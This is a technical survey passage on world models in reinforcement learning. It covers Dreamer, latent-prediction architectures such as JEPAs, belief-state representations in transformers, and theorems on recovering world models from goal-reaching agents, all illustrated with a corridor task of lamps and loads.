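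A bar marks a distribution that training holds constant in that term. The fourth term therefore moves the guess toward the correction, so the model learns to predict. The fifth term, with a tenth of the weight, moves the correction toward the guess, which makes the corrected state easier to predict. The model could reduce both terms to zero by putting nothing about the observation into $z_t$. To prevent this, the loss ignores any divergence below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits).

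### Learning in imagination

Dreamer's policy, called the actor, learns from predicted experience. The model starts from a state it computed for recorded data and predicts 15 steps ahead without observations to correct it, while the actor chooses the actions. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) reports that Dreamer's predecessor, DreamerV2, could run 2,500 such sequences at once on one graphics processor because they require no images.

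A second network, the critic, estimates the value of each imagined state, so that rewards after the fifteenth step also count. Its training target combines predicted rewards with its own later estimates:

$$R_t = \hat r_t + \gamma\, \hat c_{t+1} \big[ (1-\lambda)\, v_{t+1} + \lambda R_{t+1} \big],$$

where $v$ is the critic's estimate, $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 0.997$. At the last imagined step, $R$ is simply $v$. The actor becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to a higher $R$ than the critic expected, and a small bonus for randomness keeps it exploring. When it acts in the real environment, it picks an action directly from the current state, without the search that MuZero runs.

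In the corridor, 15 imagined steps cover almost two round trips. The actor can try turning around in the middle with a load and learn that this delays the reward, even if it has rarely done so in reality. As with MuZero, the prediction depends on how accurate the model is in situations that the data seldom cover. Dreamer can correct such errors because it keeps acting in the environment while the model trains, so a policy that exploits a model error soon produces data that contradict the model.

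DreamerV3 used the same settings on more than 150 tasks. Hafner and colleagues report that it beat MuZero on Atari with a fraction of the computation. They also report that, to their knowledge, it was the first agent to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human data or a staged sequence of easier tasks. All ten of their Minecraft agents found diamonds within 100 million steps, but by the end of training they did so in only 0.4 percent of episodes, according to the preprint *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023).

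### Is the latent state a belief state?

The recurrent state-space model follows the two stages of the belief update in a POMDP. The memory and the guess carry the state forward, as the transition probabilities do, and the encoder learns to correct it directly for the new observation. The decoder corresponds to the observation probabilities $O$. Hafner and colleagues note in the DreamerV2 paper that the loss is the standard bound for fitting a hidden Markov model conditioned on the actions, which amounts to fitting a POMDP. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) accordingly call the latent state of such models "belief-like" in *World Models*.

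Unlike L0 and U0, Dreamer's variables have no defined meanings. One could swap two values of $z_t$ and adjust the networks to match, and every prediction would stay the same. Whether a state is good depends only on the accuracy of the predicted observations, rewards and episode ends. The agent also carries forward only one sample from the corrected distribution.

In the earlier example, the agent steps left, sees "loading" and should believe with probability ¾ that it has a load. The encoder receives the observation but not the reward, so no sample of $z_t$ can reveal whether the load is there. At best, Dreamer can keep information in its memory that lets the reward model compute a ¼ chance of reward for the next step. A state that supports this prediction effectively contains the belief, although it may not contain the number ¾ anywhere.

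### The lamp and the load flag in Dreamer

The decoder has to reproduce "travel, lamp on" or "travel, lamp off", so the latent state must include the lamp. The loss terms that make the state predictable don't discourage this, because they penalise only information the model could not predict. The lamp alternates, so the model can predict it perfectly from memory. Even a lamp that switched at random would add only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats per step to the penalty, and DreamerV3 ignores amounts below 1 nat.

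The load flag doesn't help reconstruct observations, so the model retains it only because it helps predict reward. Under random movement, a reward model without the flag can do no better than predict the average reward of ⅛ for each step out of an end. Once the agent has visited an end, the flag makes an exact prediction possible.

The two pressures can differ greatly in strength. Suppose the corridor's observations were grey images of 64 by 64 pixels, the size DreamerV2 used for Atari, and that the lamp changed the brightness of each pixel by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that left out the lamp would be off by 0.05 at each pixel. DreamerV2's loss multiplies squared errors by one half, so this would add $\tfrac12 \cdot 4096 \cdot 0.05^2 \approx 5.1$ to the loss per step. Leaving out the load would add only about 0.02, through the reward term, under random movement. A network with enough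 capacity will learn both, but in one without it, encoding the lamp would reduce the loss more than 200 times as much as encoding the load.

If a designer removes the reward model, the memory may lose the flag or keep it by chance. The memory must track the agent's cell to predict observations in the middle of the corridor. It could store the cell's number, or it could store the last end visited and the distance from it. Both predict the observations equally well, so the reconstruction loss is the same for both. Only the second contains the flag, because an agent in the middle has a load exactly when it last visited the left end. If the memory stores only the cell, a reward model trained on it later will predict ⅛ at the ends, and the actor will push against the wall, like the agent whose successor features left out the load.

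Keeping the lamp in the latent state is useful if the task changes so that only deliveries with the lamp on earn a reward. MuZero's old latent states could not represent this condition. Dreamer's state already contains the lamp because of the decoder and the load because of the old reward model, so the agent needs only a new reward model, critic and actor. A later section discusses whether an agent with such a reward model values the inferred load or only the reward signal.

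### What reconstruction contributes

One can measure how much a loss contributes by blocking its gradients from reaching the latent state. The decoder or reward model still learns to make predictions from the state, but its loss no longer affects how the state is learned. When Hafner and colleagues blocked the image loss's gradients in DreamerV2, the agent did worse on 51 of 55 Atari games, better on three and the same on one.

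Hafner and colleagues repeated the test on DreamerV3 with 14 varied tasks, blocking either the reconstruction gradients or the reward and value gradients. They conclude that DreamerV3's performance "rests predominantly" on reconstruction, unlike that of agents such as MuZero.

*Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) reports scores on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft that rewards discovering new achievements. DreamerV3's published score is 14.5 percent. Without a reconstruction loss, the same kind of agent scored 3.2 percent in Hauri and Zenke's runs. Blocking the reward gradients lowered the score less, from 16.2 to 12.7 percent, but they tested this on their own variant, which replaces reconstruction with another prediction loss. That variant matched Dreamer, so an agent can do well without a decoder, and the drop to 3.2 percent shows only that Dreamer's remaining losses are too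 weak by themselves.

These results also depend on what the benchmarks include in their observations. In Minecraft, each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond earns a reward only once per episode, so the agent needs to know which ones it has already reached. Like the load flag, this could have been something the agent had to remember. But Hafner and colleagues included in the observations the largest number of each item the agent has held so far, so reconstruction preserves this information without reward gradients. Blocking those gradients would probably do more damage in an environment with more hidden facts of this kind.

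### Backgrounds that have nothing to do with the task

The opposite test fills the observations with irrelevant detail. In *TaskSense*, Islam and Huber (2026) trained DreamerV3 on six simulated control tasks, first with the usual static background and then with photographic backgrounds. They drew a new image at random for every step, which made the tasks harder than in the original version of the benchmark, where the background is a continuous video that a model could partly predict. DreamerV3's average return fell by about half.

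TaskSense filters the image before it reaches the encoder. A small network uses the previous latent state to compute a weight for each square of an 8-by-8 grid, and dims the squares with low weights. The decoder reconstructs only the filtered image. A penalty keeps the weights small. To stop the network from dimming everything, an extra loss trains it to predict the agent's last action from the change between two successive filtered images. The background doesn't respond to the agent's actions, so it doesn't help with this prediction.

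| Average return | DreamerV3, static | DreamerV3, distracting | TaskSense, static | TaskSense, distracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 849 | 125 | 865 | 140 |
| Cheetah Run | 885 | 267 | 755 | 402 |
| Hopper Hop | 266 | 1 | 221 | 2 |
| Walker Stand | 977 | 966 | 977 | 972 |
| Walker Walk | 963 | 738 | 959 | 894 |
| Walker Run | 724 | 286 | 474 | 531 |
| Mean | 777 | 397 | 708 | 490 |

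On the standard tasks, TaskSense did clearly worse than DreamerV3 in the two running tasks, though Islam and Huber write that it matches DreamerV3 overall. With distractions it did better on all six tasks, but both agents mostly failed on Cartpole and Hopper. TaskSense scored higher on Walker Run with distractions than without, and each task had only five training runs, so the figures for single tasks are probably noisy. When Islam and Huber removed the action-prediction loss, performance dropped substantially and the filter no longer focused on the moving limbs.

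The method assumes that what matters for the task is what the agent can control, a limitation they acknowledge. In the corridor, the filter would tend to remove the lamp, which does no harm in the published task. But if only deliveries made with the lamp on earned a reward, the lamp would matter even though no action affects it. Only the reward signal would then favour keeping it, and Islam and Huber describe that signal as often sparse and delayed.

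Yann LeCun goes further, arguing that reconstructing observations is never the right objective because it wastes capacity on irrelevant appearance. Several variants of Dreamer, such as *MuDreamer* (2024), do without reconstruction. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, agrees that exact pixels should not be the ultimate goal but defends reconstruction as a way to find out what a compressed state has lost. Reconstruction can show that the state has lost the lamp but not that it has lost the load, which is missing from a perfect reconstruction too.

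### Dreamer 4 and pretraining without reward

DreamerV3's results suggested that a world model could learn most of what it needs from data without rewards. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) extended this idea with Dreamer 4, which replaces the recurrent state-space model with transformers and trains in three phases.

In the first phase, a network called the tokenizer learns to compress video frames, often with a large part missing, and to reconstruct them. A second network, the dynamics model, then learns to predict the compressed frames. It needs no rewards and can learn mostly from video without recorded actions. In the second phase, Hafner and colleagues add outputs that predict the reward and the recorded actions, and continue to train the dynamics model with them. In the third, they freeze the dynamics model and improve the policy in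 imagination.

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded play, a task that takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It substantially outperformed an earlier offline agent from OpenAI while using a hundredth of the data. Because it never acts in the game during training, it cannot check its world model against the game, so Hafner and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the recordings.

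In the corridor, nothing in the first phase would train the model to track the load. The second phase could still recover it, because the reward output can use compressed frames from earlier steps, which show the end the agent visited last. This works only while that visit is among the frames the transformer receives. DreamerV3 can keep this information in memory for longer, but only because the reward model trained that memory from the start.

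## Models that predict their own latent states

A decoder like Dreamer's pushes the model to encode every visible detail in its latent state. Latent prediction removes the decoder and trains the model to predict its own next latent state instead of the next observation, so the model can leave out details that are hard to predict. Unless the designer prevents it, the model can also discard all information by mapping every observation to the same latent state.

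### A target that the model computes itself

An encoder $e$ turns each observation into a latent vector $z_t = e(o_t)$. A predictor $g$ takes this vector and the action, and guesses the next vector. When the next observation arrives, the encoder computes the actual next vector, and the loss is the squared distance between the two:

$$\lVert g(z_t, a_t) - e(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

The encoder affects both the prediction and the target, so training can reduce the loss by making the target easier to predict. In the extreme case, called collapse, the encoder gives every observation the same vector, the predictor learns that vector, and the loss is zero. Temporal-difference learning also uses its own estimates as targets, but Ni and colleagues point out that its targets include the reward, which rules out this trivial solution.

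Collapse can also be partial. Suppose the encoder in the corridor receives one observation at a time and the agent moves at random. After "travel", the next observation may be "loading", "travel" or "unloading", so a latent state that records these labels leads to prediction errors. The lamp always alternates, so a latent state that records only the lamp can be predicted without error. The loss favours this state, though the lamp never matters to the task. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026) cites several works that describe this tendency to favour slow or easily predictable features over those the task requires.

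### Preventing collapse

The most common remedy is to stop the gradient at the target. Training treats $e(o_{t+1})$ as a fixed vector and adjusts the encoder only through its effect on the prediction. Some methods compute the target with a second copy of the encoder, whose weights slowly follow those of the first.

A constant encoder still has zero loss under either remedy, but training need not arrive there. Ni and colleagues proved this for linear models. Let $z_t = \phi^\top x_t$, where $x_t$ contains the recent observations and actions and $\phi$ the encoder's weights. Let $\theta$ be the predictor's weights on $z_t$, and $\varepsilon_t$ the prediction error. If the predictor is always the best one for the current encoder, its error is uncorrelated with the latent state, since it would otherwise have used the correlation to improve. Up to a constant factor, the encoder's weights change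 at the rate $\dot\phi = -\mathbb{E}[x_t \varepsilon_t^\top]\,\theta^\top$, so

$$\phi^\top \dot\phi = -\mathbb{E}[z_t \varepsilon_t^\top]\,\theta^\top = 0.$$

The matrix $\phi^\top\phi$ therefore keeps its initial value, and columns of $\phi$ that start out independent stay independent. Without the stopped gradient, the target adds a second term to the update, and the cancellation fails.

Ni and colleagues checked this on the load/unload task with a latent state of two numbers. Over 100 runs, the overlap between the encoder's two columns stayed several orders of magnitude smaller with a stopped gradient than without. The protection was weaker in neural networks, which are not linear. In 20 partially observable grid-world tasks, the slowly updated copy preserved the number of independent dimensions, while a simple stopped gradient lost some of them. The proof also assumes that the predictor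 keeps up with the encoder, so Hauri and Zenke train their predictor with a higher learning rate.

Another remedy adds a term to the loss that rewards variety. PLDM, an earlier model, has seven loss terms, but *LeWorldModel* needs only two:

$$\lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

Here $Z$ is a batch of latent vectors. SIGReg projects them onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the distribution along each direction is from a standard normal. If the distribution is standard normal along every possible direction, the vectors follow a multidimensional standard normal distribution. A constant encoder gets a large penalty because it maps every input to the same point.

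DINO-WM avoids collapse by not training its encoder. It uses the encoder from DINOv2, an image network already trained on more than 100 million images.

None of these remedies determines which information the latent state keeps. In the corridor, encoding the alternating lamp is an easy way to satisfy SIGReg, because it adds variety to the latent states without adding prediction error.

### Goals as rewards and goals as images

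TD-MPC2 combines latent prediction with reward and value losses. It plans by predicting the results of candidate action sequences and comparing their predicted rewards plus an estimate of the value after the last step. The reward loss prevents complete collapse, because a constant latent state cannot predict rewards that vary, but it also ties the model to the tasks whose rewards it learned. TD-MPC2 has no recurrent memory, so in the corridor it would need more than the current observation as input to keep track of the load.

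Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, need no reward. *LeWorldModel* learns from recorded images and actions, and a user gives it a goal image only at planning time. The encoder turns this image into a vector $z_g$, and the planner searches for actions that minimize $\lVert \hat z_{t+H} - z_g \rVert^2$, the squared distance between the predicted final state and the goal. The planner draws 300 random action sequences, predicts where each one ends, keeps the 30 that end closest to the goal, and draws new sequences around them, repeating this up to 30 times.

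A goal image can specify only what a camera can show. In the corridor, the image for "unloading" is the same with and without a load, so an agent could fulfil the goal by walking to the right end with nothing to deliver.

The table gives success rates, in percent, from *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026). The tasks are walking between two rooms, reaching with a simulated arm, pushing a T-shaped block, and moving a cube with a robot arm.

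| Model | Two rooms | Reaching | Pushing | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 97 | 78 | 78 | 65 | 79.5 |
| DINO-WM | 100 | 79 | 74 | 86 | 84.8 |
| LeWorldModel | 87 | 86 | 96 | 74 | 85.8 |
| Fast LeWorldModel | 98 | 88 | 96 | 80 | 90.5 |

LeWorldModel predicts one step at a time and feeds each prediction into the next, so errors accumulate. A faster version predicts each future latent state directly from the current state and the actions leading to it. In Gao and Xu's test, this cut planning time from 33.7 to 16.1 seconds.

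The original model did worst, relative to the others, on the simplest task, the two rooms. Its chain of one-step predictions is a more likely cause than information missing from its latent states. *LeWorldModel*'s probes recovered the agent's position as accurately from those states as from PLDM's, and the fast version reached 98 percent with the same regularizer, SIGReg. The paper itself suggests that such a simple environment offers too little variety for SIGReg.

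Small differences between these models depend on the test conditions. Sun and Zhu (2026) report 89.3 percent for DINO-WM in *MemWM*, perhaps because they also gave it readings from the robot's own body. Their model, which adds a memory to LeWorldModel, averaged 89.9 percent. Its ten memory slots are weights learned in training, and the current latent state determines what the model retrieves from them, so the memory would not record whether an agent in the corridor had just visited the pile.

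LeWorldModel's latent states also lose details. In the cube task, a linear probe's estimates of the gripper's rotation had a correlation of only 0.12 with the true values, compared with 0.83 for DINO-WM. When a separately trained decoder turned the predicted states into images, the images showed the cube moving correctly but not the gripper's exact angle.

### Where prediction and reconstruction each do better

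Hauri and Zenke's Dreamer-CDP matched DreamerV3's score on Crafter without a reconstruction loss. It instead predicts a continuous vector that the encoder computes from the next image before any sampling.

Dreamer-CDP earned less total reward than DreamerV3 (9.8 compared with 11.7). But its Crafter score, which gives extra weight to rare achievements, was 16.2 percent, much higher than the 7.3 and 4.7 percent of two earlier versions of Dreamer without reconstruction.

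Ni and colleagues compared the approaches using agents that differed only in their extra loss. When they appended between 16 and 256 random numbers to the observations of simulated robots, the agent that predicted observations deteriorated much faster than the one that predicted latent states. In the grid-world tasks, which have clean observations and rare rewards, predicting observations worked best, followed by predicting latent states, and an agent with neither loss did worst. They recommend choosing the loss based on the type of task.

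Scardecchia and Yang tested whether one model can have both advantages. In their synthetic test, each observation consisted of two predictable numbers and 100 numbers of noise. Training on reconstruction alone gave latent states that were as hard to predict as the observations. Training on a contrastive loss, which teaches the model to pick out the true next state from among others, gave latent states that kept the two predictable numbers but lost most of the noise. Training on both losses reconstructed observations nearly as well as training on reconstruction alone, and the error in predicting the next latent state was almost 50 times lower.

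They then trained several autoencoders (an encoder with a decoder) on real video of robot arms, all to the same reconstruction quality, and trained a video model on the latent states of each. Adding latent prediction to the autoencoders' training reduced the video model's pixel error by 3 percent in familiar settings, by 14 percent on unfamiliar robot setups, and by 22.5 percent when the model generated video in two steps instead of ten. But the autoencoders trained with latent prediction needed about 35 times as many updates to reach the same reconstruction quality.

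Giving the decoder an earlier frame reduced this drawback, since the latent state then has to contain only what has changed. With this decoder and latent prediction, the video models were also better at evaluating robot policies. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.62, compared with 0.51 for the standard method. When the models generated video in two steps, it was 0.67, compared with 0.21. These correlations come from one training run per method.

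The robot experiments always included reconstruction, so they show that latent prediction is useful alongside a decoder but don't test whether it can replace one. This application needs the decoder because another AI model judges success from the generated images.

### What each kind of prediction preserves

Ni and colleagues distinguish three grades of state, introduced in the background section. An observation-predictive state is also self-predictive, and a self-predictive state is also sufficient for optimal values.

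To see why the first implies the second, recall that the agent computes its next state as $z' = f(z, a, o')$. If $z$ and $a$ determine the probability of every next observation, they also determine the probability of every next state:

$$\Pr(z' \mid h, a) = \sum_{o' :\, f(z,a,o') = z'} \Pr(o' \mid z, a)$$

The second implies the third by value iteration, starting with a value of zero for every history. Two histories with the same state have the same expected reward and the same probabilities for the next state, so each Bellman update gives them equal values. Their optimal values are therefore equal too.

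The reverse implications do not hold, as the lamp example showed for the first step. For the second, suppose that situation X gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while Y gives no reward but leads to a situation that gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. With $\gamma = \tfrac12$, X and Y both have value 1. A state that merges them is enough to predict the value but not the next reward.

Adding latent prediction to value learning makes up the difference, even without a reward model. Ni and colleagues show that the reward then follows from the values:

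$$R(z,a) = Q^{*}(z,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q^{*}(z', a')\big]$$

For a step right from U0 in the corridor, this gives $5.39 - 0.95 \cdot 4.62 = 1$, the reward for picking up a load.

The next table shows what a state must contain to make each kind of prediction exactly.

| The state predicts | Load flag | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Its next value only | can omit | can omit |
| Optimal value | must keep | can omit |
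| Its next value and reward | must keep | can omit |
| The next observation only | can omit | must keep |
| The next observation and reward | must keep | must keep |

The first and fourth rows lie outside the ordering because they include neither reward nor value. A predictive state representation belongs in the fourth row. JEPAs without reward belong in the first, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that their states are adequate for any reward.

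Ni and colleagues also prove that a state that predicts its own next value and can reproduce the current observation must predict the next observation. This is why adding a decoder to latent prediction makes the state represent the lamp again.

### Are these predictions grounded in observations?

When a new observation arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector that the agent can compare with the predictor's guess. *LeWorldModel* tests this by using the prediction error as a measure of surprise. The error rose significantly in all three test environments when an object suddenly jumped to a random place, but it rose less, and not significantly, when an object changed colour. The agent can therefore detect some unexpected changes, but it may miss changes in features that its encoder represents weakly or not at all.

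Once LeWorldModel's encoder is fixed, each number in its latent state is a function of an image. Predicting that number one step ahead is like learning a general value function that has the number as its cumulant and terminates after one step, so the prediction is grounded in the same way. DINO-WM's targets are grounded this way from the start of training.

While the encoder is still learning, a falling prediction error can mean either that the agent predicts the world better or that the encoder retains less information about it. An encoder that maps every observation to the same latent state, for example, can bring the error to zero. Ni and colleagues therefore contrast latent prediction with "grounded" methods, which learn from observations or returns.

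Memory can also let an error persist without causing any prediction error. Suppose a recurrent agent in the middle of the corridor wrongly represents that it is carrying a load. The predictor keeps this error in its predictions, and the encoder can keep it too, because no observation contradicts it. Their outputs then match at every step until the agent reaches the unloading end and receives no reward.

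In Dreamer-CDP, the target depends only on the next image, so training doesn't compare the model's memory with itself. But the image doesn't show the load, so only the reward can reveal an error in the model's memory of it.

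## World models recovered from predictors and goal-reaching agents

In every design so far, someone decided what the model should predict or what its state should contain. But a network trained only to predict the next symbol in a sequence, or an agent trained only to reach the goals it receives, may also learn a world model, even though no part of it was intended as one. The evidence for this comes from the activations of trained networks in the case of predictors, and mainly from a theorem about what one can infer from their choices in the case of goal-reaching agents.

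### Belief states in a transformer

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next token of sequences generated by hidden Markov models. The transformers received only the tokens. The researchers knew the transition probabilities, so they could compute the correct belief state after any sequence and look for it in the activations.

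One of their examples shows why good prediction requires tracking more than next-token probabilities. A process repeats a cycle of three tokens: a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random bit comes next. An observer who sees "10" cannot tell whether the 1 or the 0 was the random bit. For both observers, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the token after that is always 0 following "01", and 0 only a quarter of the time following "10". A network that kept only its next-token probabilities would treat the two cases alike and make avoidable errors one step later.

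The main test used a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief state is three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. The belief states after all possible token sequences form a fractal. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to map the 64 numbers in the transformer's last layer onto this triangle. The mapped points reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

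A flexible enough map might produce any shape from 64 numbers, so the paper includes controls. A map fitted on 20 percent of the sequences worked about as well on the other 80 percent. Shuffling the belief states among the sequences made the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. The fit also improved gradually during training.

A second process generates two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens. The transformer's layers together represented all 36 states, though no single layer did. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$).

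A recurrent network that predicts as well as possible must keep all the information from past inputs that helps predict future ones, because it cannot reread its input. This argument does not carry over directly to transformers, which can. Good prediction also does not require a linear representation. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the second process perfectly without one. Their result therefore describes what training tends to produce.

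Shai and colleagues studied processes with only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For natural language, a full belief state would have more dimensions than the network's activations, so a network could hold only a compressed version. They also did not test whether the network computes its beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule.

### What the networks represent when there are no hidden states to find

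The coin-flip example showed that tokens alone do not determine which hidden Markov model produced them. Shai and colleagues expect a network to represent beliefs over the states of the smallest model that generates the same sequences. Some processes, such as Jaeger's probability clock, have no finite hidden Markov model, and they show more clearly what a predictor learns.

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained transformers and several kinds of recurrent network on two such processes. A device with one quantum bit of memory could generate the first, Bloch Walk, whose possible states lie in a disc instead of a triangle. No device with finite quantum memory can generate the second, Moon, but a linear model with a three-number state can. "Quantum" here describes only the shape of the set of states; the data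 were ordinary token sequences and the networks ran on ordinary computers.

In both cases, a linear map from the activations reproduced the expected shape. Riechers and colleagues compared the angles between pairs of states with the angles between the networks' representations of them, and the $R^2$ was between 0.99 and 1.00. For a hidden Markov model that approximates each process by remembering the last three tokens, the $R^2$ was between 0.36 and 0.56. Untrained networks also fitted poorly. No finite hidden Markov model generates the sequences exactly, but the abstract's claim that "no finite classical circuit" could do the same job goes too far, since a digital computer ran these networks.

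Riechers and colleagues point out that the vectors they found always determine the probability of every future sequence, but are not always probabilities of hidden states. A predictive state is defined by the same property, so the evidence shows that these predictors learn the state of a PSR, in some choice of coordinates. That state looks like a belief about hidden states only when the smallest model is a hidden Markov model.

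Training a network to predict the corridor's observations would thus push it to represent the five numbers of the predictive state, or ten with the lamp, but not the load.

### A theorem about goals

Agents can learn to reach goals without learning to predict anything. Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem is well known for the claim that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller has a deterministic policy, which might take the same action in every state.

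Their own theorem assumes that an agent is competent at achieving the goals it is given. Goals are conditions on states and actions that the agent must meet now, at the next step or eventually. They can be combined into sequences, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or into alternatives, of which the agent has to achieve only one. The depth $n$ of a goal is the length of its longest sequence. The agent has failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

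The theorem concerns the probability $p$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. An observer who can only give the agent goals and watch its choices can compute an estimate $\hat p$ with

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The observer doesn't have to look inside the agent, unlike researchers who probe MuZero's latent states.

### Asking the agent to choose

Suppose the agent can see which cell of the corridor it is in, and ignore the loads. The floor of cell 2 is now slippery, so a step right reaches cell 3 with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The observer wants to find this number. The agent starts in cell 0 and may pursue either of two goals:

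- step right first, then try the slippery step ten times and succeed at most $k$ times
- step left first, then try the slippery step ten times and succeed more than $k$ times

There is no time limit, the agent can always return to cell 2 to try again, and it cannot affect how often it slips. The only decision that matters is therefore its first step, which commits it to one goal.

| $k$ | Probability of at most $k$ successes | Probability of more than $k$ successes | Better first step |
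|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | left |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | left |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | right |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | right |

The observer asks the question for each $k$ in turn. The best agent switches from left to right at $k = 7$, so the estimate is $7/10 = 0.7$. In general, the switch occurs at the median number of successes, which always differs from $10p$ by at most 1. The observer can repeat the procedure for every state, action and next state to obtain the whole transition model.

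An imperfect agent's switching point is less precise. If $\delta = \tfrac12$, the agent may choose the worse goal as long as it is at least half as likely as the better one. That allows it to step right at $k=6$ or left at $k=7$, but not to step right at $k=5$ or left at $k=8$. The estimate is therefore between 0.6 and 0.8. Ten attempts correspond to a depth of 21, one for the first step and two for each attempt together with its outcome. The theorem's bound on the error is then 0.14 for a perfect agent and 0.20 for this one.

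Deeper goals can make up for a high failure rate. For a transition with probability ½, the error bound falls to 0.1 at depth 51 if the agent is perfect and at depth 501 if its failure rate $\delta$ is 0.9. Rare events are harder to recover. If $p = 0.01$ and the depth is 21, the bound is about 0.03, which is larger than $p$, so the model recovered from even a perfect agent could give the event a probability of zero.

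### What the theorem assumes and shows

The environment must have at least two actions, finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and transition probabilities that don't change. The agent must see the state completely and choose its actions deterministically. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent learned or what it contains.

However, they assume a demanding level of competence. Each correct choice in the table gives information about $p$, so it is not surprising that one can work out $p$ from the choices of an agent that is correct for every $k$. The proof needs this competence for only about $n$ such goals per transition, not for all possible goals. Richens and colleagues expect that success at other sets of tasks would also be enough, but they have not identified everyday tasks for which this is true.

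Recovering transition probabilities from an agent's choices requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's choices can be optimal for every goal it must achieve at the next step and still reveal nothing about the size of a transition probability. For instance, if two actions have the same probability of leading to the goal state, either is optimal whatever that probability is.

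They tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. At depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 to 0.034 as the agents' experience increased from 500 to 10,000 random steps. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the bound gave no guarantee, but the average error was still low. These agents planned with an explicit model learned from their experience, so the experiment shows that the procedure can extract a model known to be present. It doesn't show that agents trained without an explicit model acquire one.

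The theorem shows that an agent's policy, taken over all goals, contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, but it doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan.

### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The first extension allows the agent to choose at random if its failure rate is below ½. An agent with a failure rate of ½ could toss a coin for its first step regardless of $k$, so its choice would reveal nothing. The bound is also looser than for a deterministic agent. With ten attempts on the slippery floor and $\delta = 0.2$, it is 0.37 instead of 0.16.

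He also simplified the goals. The goal "at most six successes in ten attempts" covers 848 alternative sequences, whereas his version offers only two. The observer asks whether the agent would rather aim for several successes in a row or for a single failure. On the slippery floor, the probability of three successes in a row is 0.34, that of a failure is 0.30, and that of four successes in a row is 0.24. A perfect agent's choices in these two cases therefore show that $p$ is between 0.68 and 0.72. The method's error shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$, faster than in the original bound.

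The other extension covers agents that see only observations. The observer can still recover the transition probabilities between the hidden states, even if all states look the same, because the agent must know $p$ to make its first choice. After that first step, the agent needs no further knowledge. It can move at random and will eventually make all the required attempts without noticing.

The result depends on the goals referring to hidden states. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the hidden dynamics, and he leaves open which transitions one could then recover. He also warns that the theorem may fail if the agent has to be quick, because wandering at random would no longer be the best policy.

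The load flag illustrates the difference. To achieve goals about L1 and U1, an agent would have to know how it picks up and loses a load. An agent whose goals mention only "loading", "travel" and "unloading" could achieve all of them with a model of the five cells, so its choices would reveal nothing about the load. To learn to choose well between goals about L1 and U1, an agent would need feedback about its load, such as a signal that it had achieved a goal. In the corridor, reward provides this signal.

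### Agents that are competent only in part

No realistic agent is good at everything. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if a deterministic policy depends only on the current state and the goal and is less than optimal, then for any failure rate below 1, it will exceed that rate on some deep enough goal. Small weaknesses can multiply over many steps, so an agent that is 1 percent less likely than the best agent to complete each step of a goal has only about 37 percent of the best agent's chance of completing 100 steps.

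They therefore certify one transition at a time. Their goals isolate a single transition, so failures elsewhere don't count. The agent chooses between exactly $r$ and exactly $r+1$ successes in $n$ attempts, and its choices for all $r$ define an interval that should contain $p$. If the true $p$ lies in it, the procedure certifies the transition and returns an estimate whose error is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-2\delta}\left(\frac{1}{2(n+1)} + \delta\, p(1-p)\right),$$

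provided that $\delta$ is below ½. The first part shrinks faster with $n$ than the original bound, but the second doesn't shrink at all, so the improvement is greatest when $\delta$ is small.

The certificate requires the true probability, or a good estimate from a simulator or recorded data. Someone who uses it therefore learns which parts of the world the agent models accurately, but little about the world itself. In a maze with 625 cells, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the test, the agent often got stuck in loops.

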